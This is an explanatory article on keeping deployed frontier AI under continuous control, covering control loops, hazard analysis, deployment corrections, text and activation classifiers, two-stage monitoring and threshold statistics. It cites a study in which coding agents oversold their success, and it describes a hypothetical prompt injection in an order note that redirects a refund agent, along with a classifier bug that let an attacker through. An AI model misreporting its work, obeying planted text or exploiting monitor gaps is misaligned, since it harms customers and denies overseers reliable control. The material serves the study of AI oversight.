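# Continuous control of deployed frontier AI without disrupting its use

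## What continuous external control is and how it can fail

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. People and companies use them to write, research and program, and increasingly give them whole tasks to do with little supervision. External control is the power of someone outside an AI system to constrain, change or stop what it does while it is in use. The company that built the model usually has this power, though a cloud company, a customer or a government can hold some of it too. Control is continuous if it works whenever the model is running. It is hard to maintain such control without disrupting the ordinary, legitimate work that makes up most of a model's use.

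A model tested before release still needs continuous external control. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives two reasons. Tests miss some dangers because users, attackers and other software put the model into situations that no tester set up. The model can also become more capable after release, when people find better ways to prompt it or connect it to new tools.

### How a hosted model is served

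A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. For a large model, the file can be several hundred gigabytes, according to *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model, so the developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers or a cloud company's. Customers send requests to the model without ever receiving the weights. People type into an app, while businesses connect their software through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another. In both cases, the text travels to a data centre, where chips compute an answer from the text and the weights, and the answer travels back to the customer.

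One model can have several such routes. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published by Anthropic in September 2025, describes serving Claude through Anthropic's own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, on three families of chip. A new safety check has to work on all of them. The postmortem covered ordinary infrastructure bugs that had made answers worse, and even those took Anthropic longer to detect and fix than it wanted.

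An agent is a model connected to tools. It works in a repeating cycle in which it plans, calls a tool, receives the result and plans the next step. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) point out in *AIR* that the effects of these steps accumulate, so a series of actions that each look harmless can cause harm.

In a hypothetical case, a furniture retailer uses a hosted model as a customer-service agent that can look up orders, send emails and pay refunds of up to $200. The model runs on the developer's servers, while the retailer's bank pays the refunds. Each step the agent takes requires another response from the model, so the developer can stop the agent between any two steps, but it cannot recover money that has already been paid. If the model ran on the retailer's own machines, the developer could not stop the agent this way.

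### Control and oversight

Oversight means watching and reviewing what a system does, with or without the power to intervene immediately. Policy documents often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably, but Manheim and Homewood (2025) try to distinguish them in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. Borrowing from the literature on company boards, they define control as the capacity "to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". In their account, control operates before or during the system's activity and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either operates at the level of policy and governance or takes place after the event, when it can detect failures, remedy them and give people a reason to avoid future ones.

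At the furniture retailer, the $200 cap is control and the weekly audit of the refund log is oversight. An alarm that wakes an engineer is also oversight, and it prevents nothing until the engineer suspends the agent. Manheim and Homewood argue that preventive oversight always needs some control behind it. In their scheme, a government's shutdown order is governance, and it also needs someone with access to the servers to carry it out.

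The boundary between control and oversight depends partly on how the system is described. A factory with a human inspector at the end of the line can be described as a machine with separate oversight, or as a single system with a person inside its control loop. Manheim and Homewood accept either description as long as the company documents which it means and how the arrangement works. They are more critical of using the phrase "human in the loop" as a reassurance, because a person whose job is to approve decisions the computer has already made adds very little.

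Control also depends on someone being able to specify what the system may and may not do, either in advance or as situations arise. Engineers can do this in advance for a fuel injector, so nobody needs to watch one, but they can't do it for a general-purpose agent. Oversight depends on noticing the failure, and it can repair the damage only if the damage is reversible, as when a bank catches a fraudulent transfer in time to undo it. Manheim and Homewood conclude that robust control of frontier systems may not be possible. Their conclusion concerns very autonomous systems with unknown risks, and a tool that can only issue refunds up to a fixed limit is much easier to control. Much of what developers sell probably falls between these two cases.

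### The control loop

Working control is a loop of five steps: observe, judge, decide, act and restore. For the retailer's agent, observing means recording incoming messages, the model's answers and each tool call. Judging means estimating whether a given refund is fraudulent. Deciding means choosing a response, by a fixed rule or by asking a person. Acting means carrying out that response, such as blocking the payment or suspending the agent. Restoring means recovering the money, removing whatever caused the fraud and putting the agent back to work. This last step comes from incident response, the way security teams handle break-ins, and is easy to leave out of a plan focused on stopping harmful actions.

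Acting is often the easiest of the five. In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (September 2026), Hall quotes Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND on stopping a system locally: "You literally unplug a cable." Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that the trouble lies with the people, who may have to decide before they have all the information.

Xiao and colleagues built most of the loop into software called AIR and timed it. A developer writes short rules in plain language, each specifying which tool triggers a check, what counts as an incident and how to repair it. After every step that matches a rule, the agent inspects its surroundings. If it finds an incident, it contains the damage, restores what it can, ends the task and writes a new rule to block similar plans in future. In tests on coding agents, web-browsing agents and agents that handle objects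 in a simulated home, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5, AIR detected over 90 percent of incidents. AIR is not quite external control, because the agent that caused the incident also judges and repairs it. If that agent reasons badly about its task, it may also reason badly about the check.

Xiao and colleagues recorded no restoration by AIR in 18 of the 25 categories of risky coding task, because they classed the incidents as irreversible. These categories included posting sensitive files online and deleting them. AIR could only try to prevent a repeat of such incidents, though a few of the 18, such as a badly written search pattern, look fixable.

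### Three measures and how they pull against each other

Response time runs from the start of harmful activity until someone or something has stopped it. Four of the five steps use it up, so control prevents a harm only if

time to observe + time to judge + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is done.

Supervision can fail when harm occurs before the controller can react, which Manheim and Homewood list among the most critical failures. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault.

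The sum can be large even when each part seems reasonable. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) cites a 30-minute delay from OpenAI's published account of how it reviews its internal coding agents. If the retailer reviewed its agent with the same delay, and the agent paid a fraudulent $40 refund every two seconds, it would pay 900 refunds, or $36,000, before anyone looked.

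A reliable check produces few false alarms, which are legitimate requests or actions it flags as harmful, and few missed cases, which are harmful ones it lets through. Interruption of legitimate use means everything honest users lose because of the controls, through refused requests, weaker answers, waiting and outages.

False alarms cause a good deal of interruption, but a check that never raises one can still be a nuisance. AIR raised none on 85 safe tasks, and yet the average safe household task went from 27 to 40 seconds and the average browser task from 65 to 91, simply because the checks took time. (Zero in 85 is encouraging and no more than that. If those tasks were a fair sample of ordinary use, a true rate as high as about 3.5 percent would still be compatible with it.)

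Xiao and colleagues suggest running a small, fast model alongside the agent to check each step without holding up the work. Because the agent may then finish its next step before the last one has been checked, they add a short pause between steps, which loses some of the time saved. Most improvements involve a similar trade-off. A stricter check misses less but wrongly flags more customers. Sending doubtful cases to a person may improve the judgement but adds minutes or hours to the response.

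Sometimes a change makes all three measures worse. O'Brien and colleagues warn of alert fatigue, in which people start dismissing alarms once most of them have proved false. If a retailer makes its fraud alarm more sensitive, it can interrupt more customers, and its engineer may take longer to get up or not get up at all. O'Brien and colleagues propose grading the responses, with a low threshold for mild ones such as filtering an answer and a high threshold for a shutdown.

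### Four ways a control action can be unsafe

A stop command can itself do harm. Safety engineers can find out when by using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control that can happen even when no part breaks. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines an unsafe control action as one that leads to a hazard in a particular context and worst-case environment. In its example, an aircraft's automatic brake can fail to brake after landing, brake during takeoff, brake too late after touchdown, or let go before the aircraft has slowed down.

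A command can be unsafe in four ways: it is missing, it comes when it should not, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts for the wrong length of time. Leveson and Thomas call this list provably complete. Braking too weakly or to one side counts as a form of the second. Whether a command is unsafe depends largely on context, since the same brake command is right on landing and dangerous on takeoff.

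Suppose a fraudster plants text in an order note at the furniture retailer, and the text leads the agent to pay refunds to the fraudster's card. The control action is to suspend the agent.

1. The suspension never comes. Each refund is small and looks ordinary, and the check examines them singly.
2. The suspension comes when it should not. The retailer has recalled a bunk bed that collapses, hundreds of parents ask for refunds in an hour, and the surge resembles fraud. The agent goes down just when customers most need to reach it.
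3. The suspension comes at the wrong time. Half an hour late, it follows 900 bad refunds. Too early can hurt as well: if it lands while the agent is exchanging an honest customer's order, after the cancellation and before the replacement, the customer has neither.
4. The suspension lasts for the wrong length of time. The retailer lifts it after ten minutes because the alarms have ceased, as they were bound to with the agent switched off, and the planted text is still there. Or an engineer removes the text the same day and the agent stays down for three weeks because nobody knows who may turn it back on.

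In STPA, a needless stop is a safety failure, listed in the same table as a stop that never came, so shutting down is not always the cautious choice. A failure stays in the table even if a safeguard elsewhere might prevent the harm. For example, the retailer's bank might reverse the refunds, but the late suspension is still listed because analysts assume the bank might not.

Mylius (2025) notes in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that the method also works on systems already in use. Carlucci and colleagues applied it to a generic frontier developer whose own engineers use a coding agent. For the command that kills a running copy of the model, they filled in three of the four types and left the fourth, duration, blank, presumably because a kill command is instantaneous. A suspension lasts for some time, so its duration matters a good deal for a commercial service.

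They also traced causes. An approval procedure can use up the time in which a stop would have helped. Staff may trust a system because it has behaved well so far, or hold back because stopping it would be bad for them personally. After one bad incident, a team may overcorrect and start stopping things that are working normally. Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed their developer from public documents and present all this as possibilities they have not confirmed at any real company. One finding, however, comes directly from the published safety frameworks and related documents, which name an official who may widen a model's deployment before a full audit but no counterpart who may narrow it. The companies may well have such a person internally.

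### The 2023 proposal for deployment corrections

Much of this thinking entered AI policy with a report by O'Brien and colleagues, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published in September 2023. They observed that work on catastrophic risk had concentrated on testing before release, with very little on what to do when a model already in use turned out to be dangerous. They proposed five kinds of "deployment corrections": blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing capabilities or features, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down. Developers would apply these within a four-stage process of preparation, monitoring, execution, and recovery with follow-up. Preparation includes arranging substitutes for customers who could not safely lose the service, and writing contracts so that a promise of uptime does not push a developer to restore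 a dangerous model.

One of their imagined incidents shows how preparation shortens the decision step. Between one and two in the morning, a model starts giving answers unrelated to the questions. An automatic limit cuts off everyone except a short list of essential users. By five, the security team has concluded that there was a hack. The chief executive is asleep, but the team leader orders a full shutdown without further approval because the playbook allows it.

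Later frameworks built on the proposal or addressed similar problems. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) includes deployment corrections as one layer in a wider set of defences. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) grades its responses by severity, from closer monitoring to shutting down networks and denying computing power. It also considers incidents in which containment works temporarily but nobody regains control.

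The 2023 report had mostly set such cases aside. Its five corrections all assume that the developer, or another company upstream, still controls access to the model, and the report describes them as "largely unenforceable" for models whose weights are public. They would be just as hard to enforce on a stolen copy of the weights. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made all their other recommendations depend on keeping control of access, and left open whether regulation could require it.

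## Checking each request while the model runs

An inline check runs while a model is handling a request, and can block or redirect the request before the result takes effect. It has to observe, judge and act within the time the model takes to answer, which may be a few seconds. The user waits for the check and the developer pays for the computing, so a check that works well can still be too slow or expensive to run on every request.

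### What a check reads and when it can act

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It reads the whole prompt, then writes its answer one token at a time. The prompt usually contains much more than the user typed. When a customer asks the furniture retailer's agent about a refund, the prompt also includes the retailer's instructions, the conversation so far, the order record and any files or search results the agent has fetched. A check limited to the customer's message would miss instructions that a fraudster planted in an order note.

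A check can also examine the answer as the model generates it, including any tool call in progress. Whoever runs the model can also check its internal activations, the numbers its layers compute for every token. A classifier scores the text or activations, and the system acts if the score passes a threshold.

If the prompt alone scores too high, the system can refuse before the model writes anything. Once the answer has begun, the server can hold each token until the classifier has scored it, which delays the user a little. Or it can send text immediately and cut the answer off when the score gets too high, but by then the user has read the beginning. A lag in scoring matters less for tool calls. A refund call, for example, does nothing until the model has finished writing it and the retailer's software carries it out, so a check running a few tokens behind can still stop the payment, as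 long as the software waits for the score.

A server can't cut off an answer instantly. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes open-source software for running activation classifiers on live traffic. Serving programs such as vLLM batch many users' requests together and process them in rounds, and a stop command takes effect only in the next round. The model therefore writes at least one more token, and perhaps a few more under heavy load. If the server pauses for a slow classifier, it delays every request in the batch, including those that aren't being checked.

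A classifier running alongside the model avoids the wait but can fall behind. Khatri tested this with a classifier about twice as slow as the model. When the software discarded readings that the classifier could not process in time, about half of all readings went unchecked. Throughput fell by 53 percent when the software waited for the classifier instead.

The operator also has to decide what happens when a check times out. When the classifier is overloaded, letting requests through (failing open) removes its protection, while stopping them (failing closed) blocks some requests needlessly. Khatri thinks safety checks should fail closed and quality checks should fail open.

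### Separate text classifiers

The most direct kind of check is a second language model that reads the text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the version Anthropic built to keep information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from its users. The team wrote a "constitution" that lists permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as help acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote many example conversations of both kinds, and the team trained classifiers on them.

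One classifier checks the prompt before the answer begins. Another scores the answer at every token, estimating whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score crosses a threshold, the answer stops.

An early prototype refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for commercial use. Sharma and colleagues then lengthened the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and switched to a smaller model as the classifier. In an automated test using requests about chemical weapons, the improved system blocked 95 percent of harmful attempts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 14 percent for the model alone. It increased the computation needed to produce answers by 23.7 percent.

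It also raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 from Claude.ai. That is about 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.55 points.

A good classifier is useless if the surrounding software doesn't stop an answer once it is flagged. During testing, one participant appeared to have defeated the prototype completely because a bug let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

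Text classifiers work with any model because they need only the text. The retailer could run one on its own agent's messages without asking the developer. But the classifier is a second model that has to process the whole conversation again, and an agent's session may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long.

### Classifiers that read internal activity

An activation classifier, which researchers usually call a probe, avoids most of that work because the guarded model has already done it. The simplest kind computes

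score = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations for one token, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate the cost for a mid-sized Google model, Gemma 3 27B. Reading every layer takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate small model with four billion parameters takes about eight billion, or some 20,000 times as many.

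It is harder to turn the scores of single tokens into a verdict on a long text. Averaging doesn't work: if 20 tokens out of 10,000 score 0.9 and the rest score close to zero, the average is about 0.002. Taking the highest single score makes the check jumpy. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, used a running average that gives half its weight to the newest token:

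average now = ½ × newest score + ½ × previous average

They then took the highest value the running average reached. One isolated token scoring 0.9 raises the average only to 0.45, while three in a row raise it to 0.79.

Google DeepMind also had trouble with long texts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that activation classifiers trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Training on long prompts would have cost over ten times as much, so they redesigned the classifiers to look for the highest-scoring short stretch of text. Their best classifiers spotted requests for help with cyberattacks about as accurately as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did when prompted to do the same, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since put classifiers informed by this work into Gemini.

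The classifier can also have a memory, a small internal state that it updates at every token so that each score reflects what came earlier. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built such a classifier for Reflection AI's model Beam and trained it on about a million labelled passages from agents' sessions. With a threshold meant to flag at most 5 percent of harmless sessions, it caught 93.1 percent of harmful passages. Kimi K3, a large language model reading the same text, caught 72.7 percent.

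This comparison somewhat favors the activation classifier, which was trained on sessions of the same kind, whereas Kimi K3 had only a prompt and one attempt per passage. On single requests outside a session, Kimi K3 and two other language models outperformed the classifier when Alfano and colleagues allowed few false alarms.

The timing of an alarm matters for control because a late alarm can still interrupt a long break-in but cannot withhold an answer the user has already read. Among 2,828 harmful sessions, the first alarm came before or during the first harmful passage in 1,865 and after it in 795 (28%). No alarm came in the other 168.

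Alfano and colleagues also measured the delay on working servers, holding back every token until the classifier had scored it. With 64 simultaneous users, the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, and total output fell by 4.8 percent. Moving the classifier to its own chip reduced the loss in output to 0.6 percent but meant the servers needed five chips instead of four.

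Only someone with access to the model's internals can use this method. The retailer can't, because its agent runs on the developer's servers. An activation classifier is also specific to one model, and Khatri warns that its accuracy may drop when the developer updates that model.

Activation classifiers also need labelled examples. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, tested the trade-off between examples and computing at OpenAI, on tasks such as recognising harassment and violence. Asking a language model whether a passage contained violence required no examples, but it used extra computing every time. Activation classifiers used almost no extra computing and could do substantially better with enough training examples. Asking the question first and then reading the activations worked well with fewer examples,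 but it also required extra computing.

### Checks that finish before the answer begins

Some checks examine only the prompt. If a check blocks the request, the user gets a refusal instead of half an answer and has received nothing harmful. Prompts also contain most of the tokens a service processes, which is one reason Cunningham and colleagues studied monitors that use little compute only on prompts.

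They trained each monitor on about 70,000 artificial prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons, and compared it with separate text classifiers of several sizes. The activation classifier with the running average used an estimated 0.1 percent as much compute as the guarded model. It performed better than a text classifier that used 2 percent and worse than one that used 9 percent.

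Another monitor reused the guarded model's work up to its last layer and retrained only that layer as a classifier. For about 4 percent, it came close to a separate classifier costing 25 percent. (Both of the low cost figures are illustrations, since Anthropic does not disclose the design of its models, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.)

The running average adds no delay. The retrained layer adds a little, because the model has to process a question that the system appends to the prompt. The main weakness of the study is that nobody tried to defeat these monitors. The harmful prompts came from an automatic generator and from people attacking a different system, and a determined attacker might do better against a monitor built into the model.

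All of these monitors learn from examples of harm. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, do without them. Their method looks at how far the activations move from each layer to the next as the model finishes reading the prompt. It computes, for each layer,

s = ‖(δ − μ) / σ‖

where δ is the change between that layer and the next, and μ and σ (here a standard deviation) are the average and the usual spread of that change over 200 ordinary prompts. The method combines the results for all layers into one number. If the number is unusually high, the system sends a standard refusal and the model writes nothing.

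The check slowed the models by less than 0.1 percent. In the main tests, which concerned hidden misbehaviour planted during training, it missed fewer than 1 percent of harmful prompts on average for two of the four models. But it also refused 12 to 16 percent of harmless prompts, above the 10 percent Min and colleagues had aimed for. The method detects what is unusual, and honest requests are often unusual. The 200 ordinary prompts also have to resemble the model's intended work. A general set did not work for email or questions about code. The four models had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for frontier models.

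A prompt-only check also doesn't cover the model's answer. This is a serious gap in a chat, where an innocent-looking prompt can lead to a harmful reply. The gap is smaller for an agent, because each tool result goes into a new prompt along with the agent's earlier steps, and the check runs on that prompt too.

### Two-stage checking

A false alarm rate of 12 percent is hopeless if every alarm means a refusal. It is tolerable if an alarm means only that a better classifier takes a look. In two-stage checking, a cheap classifier screens all traffic and passes the suspicious part to an expensive one. The average cost is

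c = c1 + e × c2

where c1 is the cost of the first stage, c2 is what the second stage would cost if it ran on everything, and e is the share of traffic passed on. Suppose the first stage adds 1 percent to the cost of running the model, the second would add 25 percent, and 5 percent of traffic goes on to it. The total is

1% + 0.05 × 25% = 2.25%

which is less than a tenth of the cost of using the expensive classifier alone. If the first stage became more nervous and passed on 20 percent, the total would be 6 percent, still a bargain. Cunningham and colleagues use the same formula in their study of cheap monitors, counting only harmless traffic in e on the assumption that harmful requests are too rare to affect the bill. The formula does assume that the requests passed on are of ordinary length. If long sessions set off the first stage more often, the real cost will be higher.

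Only the requests that the first classifier passes on have to wait for the second. But the second never checks requests that the first classifies as harmless, so an attacker who can reliably fool the first, weaker classifier does not have to fool the stronger one. If the first catches 95 percent of harmful requests and the second catches 95 percent of those, the system catches about 90 percent.

On fixed test sets, using two classifiers in sequence sometimes worked better than using only the second, which takes more compute. Cunningham and colleagues think this happens because the two make different mistakes, so the first filters out many requests the second would have wrongly flagged.

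Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. Their system lets a request through if the activation classifier gives it a very low score, flags it if the score is very high, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify. With about 8 percent of requests going to Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either classifier alone, though the uncertainty was large. The first stage can also detect a subject instead of harm, as it does in OpenAI's checks on biology.

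### The successor to Constitutional Classifiers

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described how Anthropic adopted two-stage checking in the successor to its 2025 system. The old system used one classifier to read the prompt and another to read the answer, so neither could recognise harm that was apparent only from the two together. The researchers first replaced both with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer alongside the prompt. This was harder to get past but used 50 percent more compute than the old pair.

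Next they put a smaller text classifier, about a third as expensive, in front of the main one and had it pass on roughly 10 percent of traffic. Together with a newer model and more efficient software, this made the system 5.4 times cheaper. If the main classifier's cost is 1, the formula gives a total of 1/3 + 0.10 × 1, or about 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77 percent of that, so making the main classifier cheaper would have saved little.

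An activation classifier, which takes almost no extra compute, replaced the small text classifier. It reads all the layers of the guarded model, in this case Claude Sonnet 4.5, while that model writes its answer. When its score passes a threshold, a text classifier based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The final score combines the two classifiers because they tend to make different mistakes, with 55 percent of the weight on the activation classifier and 45 percent on the text classifier.

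| System | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Production traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 test attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Two text classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Activation classifier, then both combined | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

The added computing has fallen enough to make checking each request practical. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts it at roughly 1 percent on traffic for Claude Opus 4. This fits the table, since 3.5 percent of the original 23.7 percent is about 0.8 percent.

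The evidence on refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87 percent drop, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent, but the first figure came from a sample of conversations, the second is a share of individual queries, and the two measurements involved different classifiers. In the table, refusals fell by about a third from the old system to the final one, but rose when the activation classifier was introduced.

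In a month-long trial on production traffic, the activation classifier passed about 5.5 percent of traffic on for further checking. Only about one in 110 of those cases ended in a refusal, or about 0.05 percent of all traffic. Some of the refusals were presumably correct, so the false alarm rate was lower than that.

People hired to break the final system found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. They had found five in 569,000 attempts on the version with two text classifiers, which is equivalent to one or two in 198,000. The final step therefore probably let the system run with much less computation without noticeably changing its resistance to attack.

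All this concerns weapons of mass destruction, which few customers ask about. Cybersecurity is harder, because people defending a computer system ask for much the same help as people attacking one. The classifier that Alfano and colleagues built for Beam flagged 0.56 percent of ordinary coding sessions and 5.4 percent of the harmless sessions in a more difficult test set. A stricter threshold for flagging reduced the 5.4 percent to about 1 percent, but it also reduced the share of harmful passages caught from 93 percent to 65 percent.

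## False alarms, missed cases and where to set the threshold

Once a classifier is finished, its operator can adjust only the threshold, and lowering it catches more harm but interrupts more legitimate work. A better classifier can catch more harm while interrupting less of that work. After Sharma and colleagues reworked their early prototype, a version covering the same kinds of weapons refused about 1.74 percent of Claude.ai traffic, compared with 44 percent for the prototype, and let through fewer of a sample of recorded attacks. The attackers had targeted the prototype, so the attack comparison favors the newer version.

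One way to choose the threshold is to fix the rate of false alarms first and then measure how much harm gets through. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds at which their classifiers would refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and then paid people to attack the resulting systems. Two of the systems they calibrated this way refused less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's own traffic, and one of the two refused nearly twice as much as the other. The same threshold can therefore give quite different refusal rates, depending on who is asking and what they ask about.

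### Why most alarms are false when harm is rare

Suppose a service handles 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its classifier catches 95 percent of the harmful ones. It flags 950 harmful requests and misses 50. It also flags some of the 99,999,000 legitimate ones, and because there are so many of these, they swamp the rest:

share of flags that are correct = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

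where b is the share of requests that are harmful, r is the share of harmful requests the classifier catches, and f is the false alarm rate.

| False alarm rate | Legitimate requests flagged per day | Harmful requests flagged per day | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | about 380,000 | 950 | 0.25% (1 in 401) |
| 0.05% | about 50,000 | 950 | 1.9% (1 in 54) |
| 0.001% | about 1,000 | 950 | 49% |

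The two higher rates are Anthropic's refusal figures for its 2025 and 2026 classifiers, used here only as a proxy for false alarm rates. The figure of 1,000 harmful requests is invented.

At a false alarm rate of 0.05 percent, the classifier wrongly flags only one in 2,000 legitimate requests, but about 98 percent of its flags are wrong. Even if it caught all 1,000 harmful requests, the share of correct flags would rise only from 1.9 to 2.0 percent. To make half the flags correct, the developer would have to cut false alarms to about one in 100,000 legitimate requests.

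The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common harm is in a given group of users. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used a language model to judge 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Agents severely oversold their success in 1.8 percent of sessions from a public collection, but in only 0.1 percent of sessions at Transluce, Zhang's organisation. If a check caught 95 percent of such sessions and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others, about 64 percent of its flags would be correct on the public collection and about 9 percent at Transluce.

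Rare harm is also hard to measure. The 0.1 percent at Transluce amounts to about four sessions. A judge that wrongly flagged one honest session in a thousand would have found about as many even if there had been no overselling. Zhang took particular care to avoid false positives among the severe cases.

### Long tasks and repeated checks

An agent may go through a check at every step, so a false alarm rate that is tolerable for a single request can be ruinous for a long task. If each check on a legitimate task has a probability f of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

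1 − (1 − f)^n

With a false alarm rate of f = 0.05 percent per check, a task with n = 1,000 checks has about a 39 percent chance of at least one false alarm. With f = 0.38 percent, the chance is about 98 percent. To interrupt no more than 1 percent of such tasks, the developer would need a false alarm rate of about 0.001 percent per check.

The formula assumes that the checks are independent, so that a false alarm at one step doesn't change the chance of another, and that every task has the same f. Both assumptions are probably false in practice. An agent carries much of the same text from one step to the next, so whatever set off the classifier once may well do so again. Some tasks, such as testing a company's defences against hackers, look suspicious throughout.

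Suppose 1 percent of tasks have a false alarm rate of 5 percent per check, and the other 99 percent never set off the classifier. The average is still 0.05 percent. If each task has 1,000 checks, about 1 percent of tasks get interrupted instead of 39 percent, but each of those gets interrupted about 50 times. Most customers would notice nothing, while a few would find the service useless.

Whatever the pattern, the average number of false alarms per task is n × f, which is 0.5 in this example. The chance of at least one false alarm in a task is between 0.05 and 50 percent. That range is too wide to be much use, so a developer has to measure false alarms on whole tasks.

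*Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and interrupts at the first unsound step. The monitor let about 98 percent of valid lines of reasoning run to the end and needlessly stopped the other 2 percent. If each line had 40 steps and the checks were independent, the false alarm rate would be about 0.05 percent per step. Someone comparing two products could easily think one with a 2 percent rate per task was much worse than one with a 0.05 percent rate per check, even though the two could perform equally well.

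Repeated checks also give the system more chances to catch a harmful task. If a task has ten harmful steps and a check has a 20 percent chance of catching each one, it would catch at least one 89 percent of the time, again assuming independence. The real gain is probably smaller, because an attacker whose disguise works at one step can use it at the next.

### When an interruption is worth its cost

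Whether to accept all these false alarms depends on what they cost and what the correct alarms prevent. Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, C the cost of interrupting it needlessly, and H the harm that an interruption would avert. Interrupting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and carrying on has an expected cost of p × H. Interrupting is therefore better when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

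which rearranges to

p > C / (C + H)

If holding a refund needlessly costs the furniture retailer $5 in staff time and goodwill, and a fraudulent refund costs it $200, the retailer should hold any refund with more than a 2.4 percent chance of being fraudulent. Suspending the whole agent needlessly might cost $2,000 in lost business, so suspending it to prevent the same $200 loss would make sense only if the chance of fraud were above 91 percent. This arithmetic underlies O'Brien and colleagues' advice to set a low threshold for mild responses and a high one for shutdowns.

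In the example of 100 million requests, interrupting every flagged request at the 0.05 percent rate is worthwhile on average if each correct interruption prevents at least 53 times as much harm as a needless one causes. At the 0.38 percent rate, it has to prevent at least 400 times as much. Blocking help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people would easily meet either requirement, but blocking an insult is unlikely to.

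The rule should apply to the requests just above the threshold, because the average across all flagged requests can mislead. The highest-scoring requests may be harmful half the time, while those just above the threshold almost never are. If these don't meet the rule, the threshold is too low, even when the flags as a whole are worth acting on.

H is also smaller than the total harm. An interruption prevents little harm if the user can find the same answer in a library, or if the alarm comes after the user has read the model's answer.

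The classifier's score usually can't be used directly as p, because a score of 0.99 rarely means a 99 percent chance of harm. Developers often train classifiers on sets in which half the examples are harmful, as Anthropic did in its study of monitors that use little compute. On such a set, a well-calibrated score of 0.99 means that harmful examples outnumber harmless ones by 99 to 1 at that score. If only one real request in 100,000 is harmful, the odds shrink by a factor of about 100,000, and the same score means a probability of about 0.1 percent. This estimate assumes that real requests resemble the training examples in everything but the share that is harmful.

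In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) measured the benefits and harms of a mild interruption. Four small open models solved maths problems step by step, stating their confidence after each step. Theron replaced some of these statements with a confidence of 10 percent, as a monitor might when it detects a possible mistake, and others with 95 percent for comparison. The low-confidence statements helped the models recover from real errors, but also made them abandon sound reasoning.

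For Llama-3.1-8B, with an instruction to recheck its work whenever confidence was low, doubt raised the share of correct final answers by 15.9 percentage points after an error. After a sound step, it lowered the share by 22.8 points. A monitor would therefore have to be right at least

22.8 / (22.8 + 15.9) = 59%

of the time to do more good than harm. Across the four models, with and without the instruction, the break-even point ranged from 20.5 to 81.4 percent. (The lowest figure is shaky, because the loss on sound steps in that case could have been chance.) A monitor that is right half the time would thus improve one model's results and damage another's, so a developer that replaces the model may need a new threshold even if the monitor stays the same.

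### Thresholds with statistical guarantees

A developer that picks a threshold by trial and error knows the false alarm rate only on the data it tested. Statistical calibration can put an upper limit on the rate for future data, under certain assumptions.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, studied a simple monitor that follows a safety score while a model produces its answer, and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. To set the threshold, they take n safe answers that people or a reliable grader have labelled. For each possible threshold, they work out R, the share of these answers that would have set off an alarm at any point. They then choose the most sensitive threshold for which

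n/(n + 1) × R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

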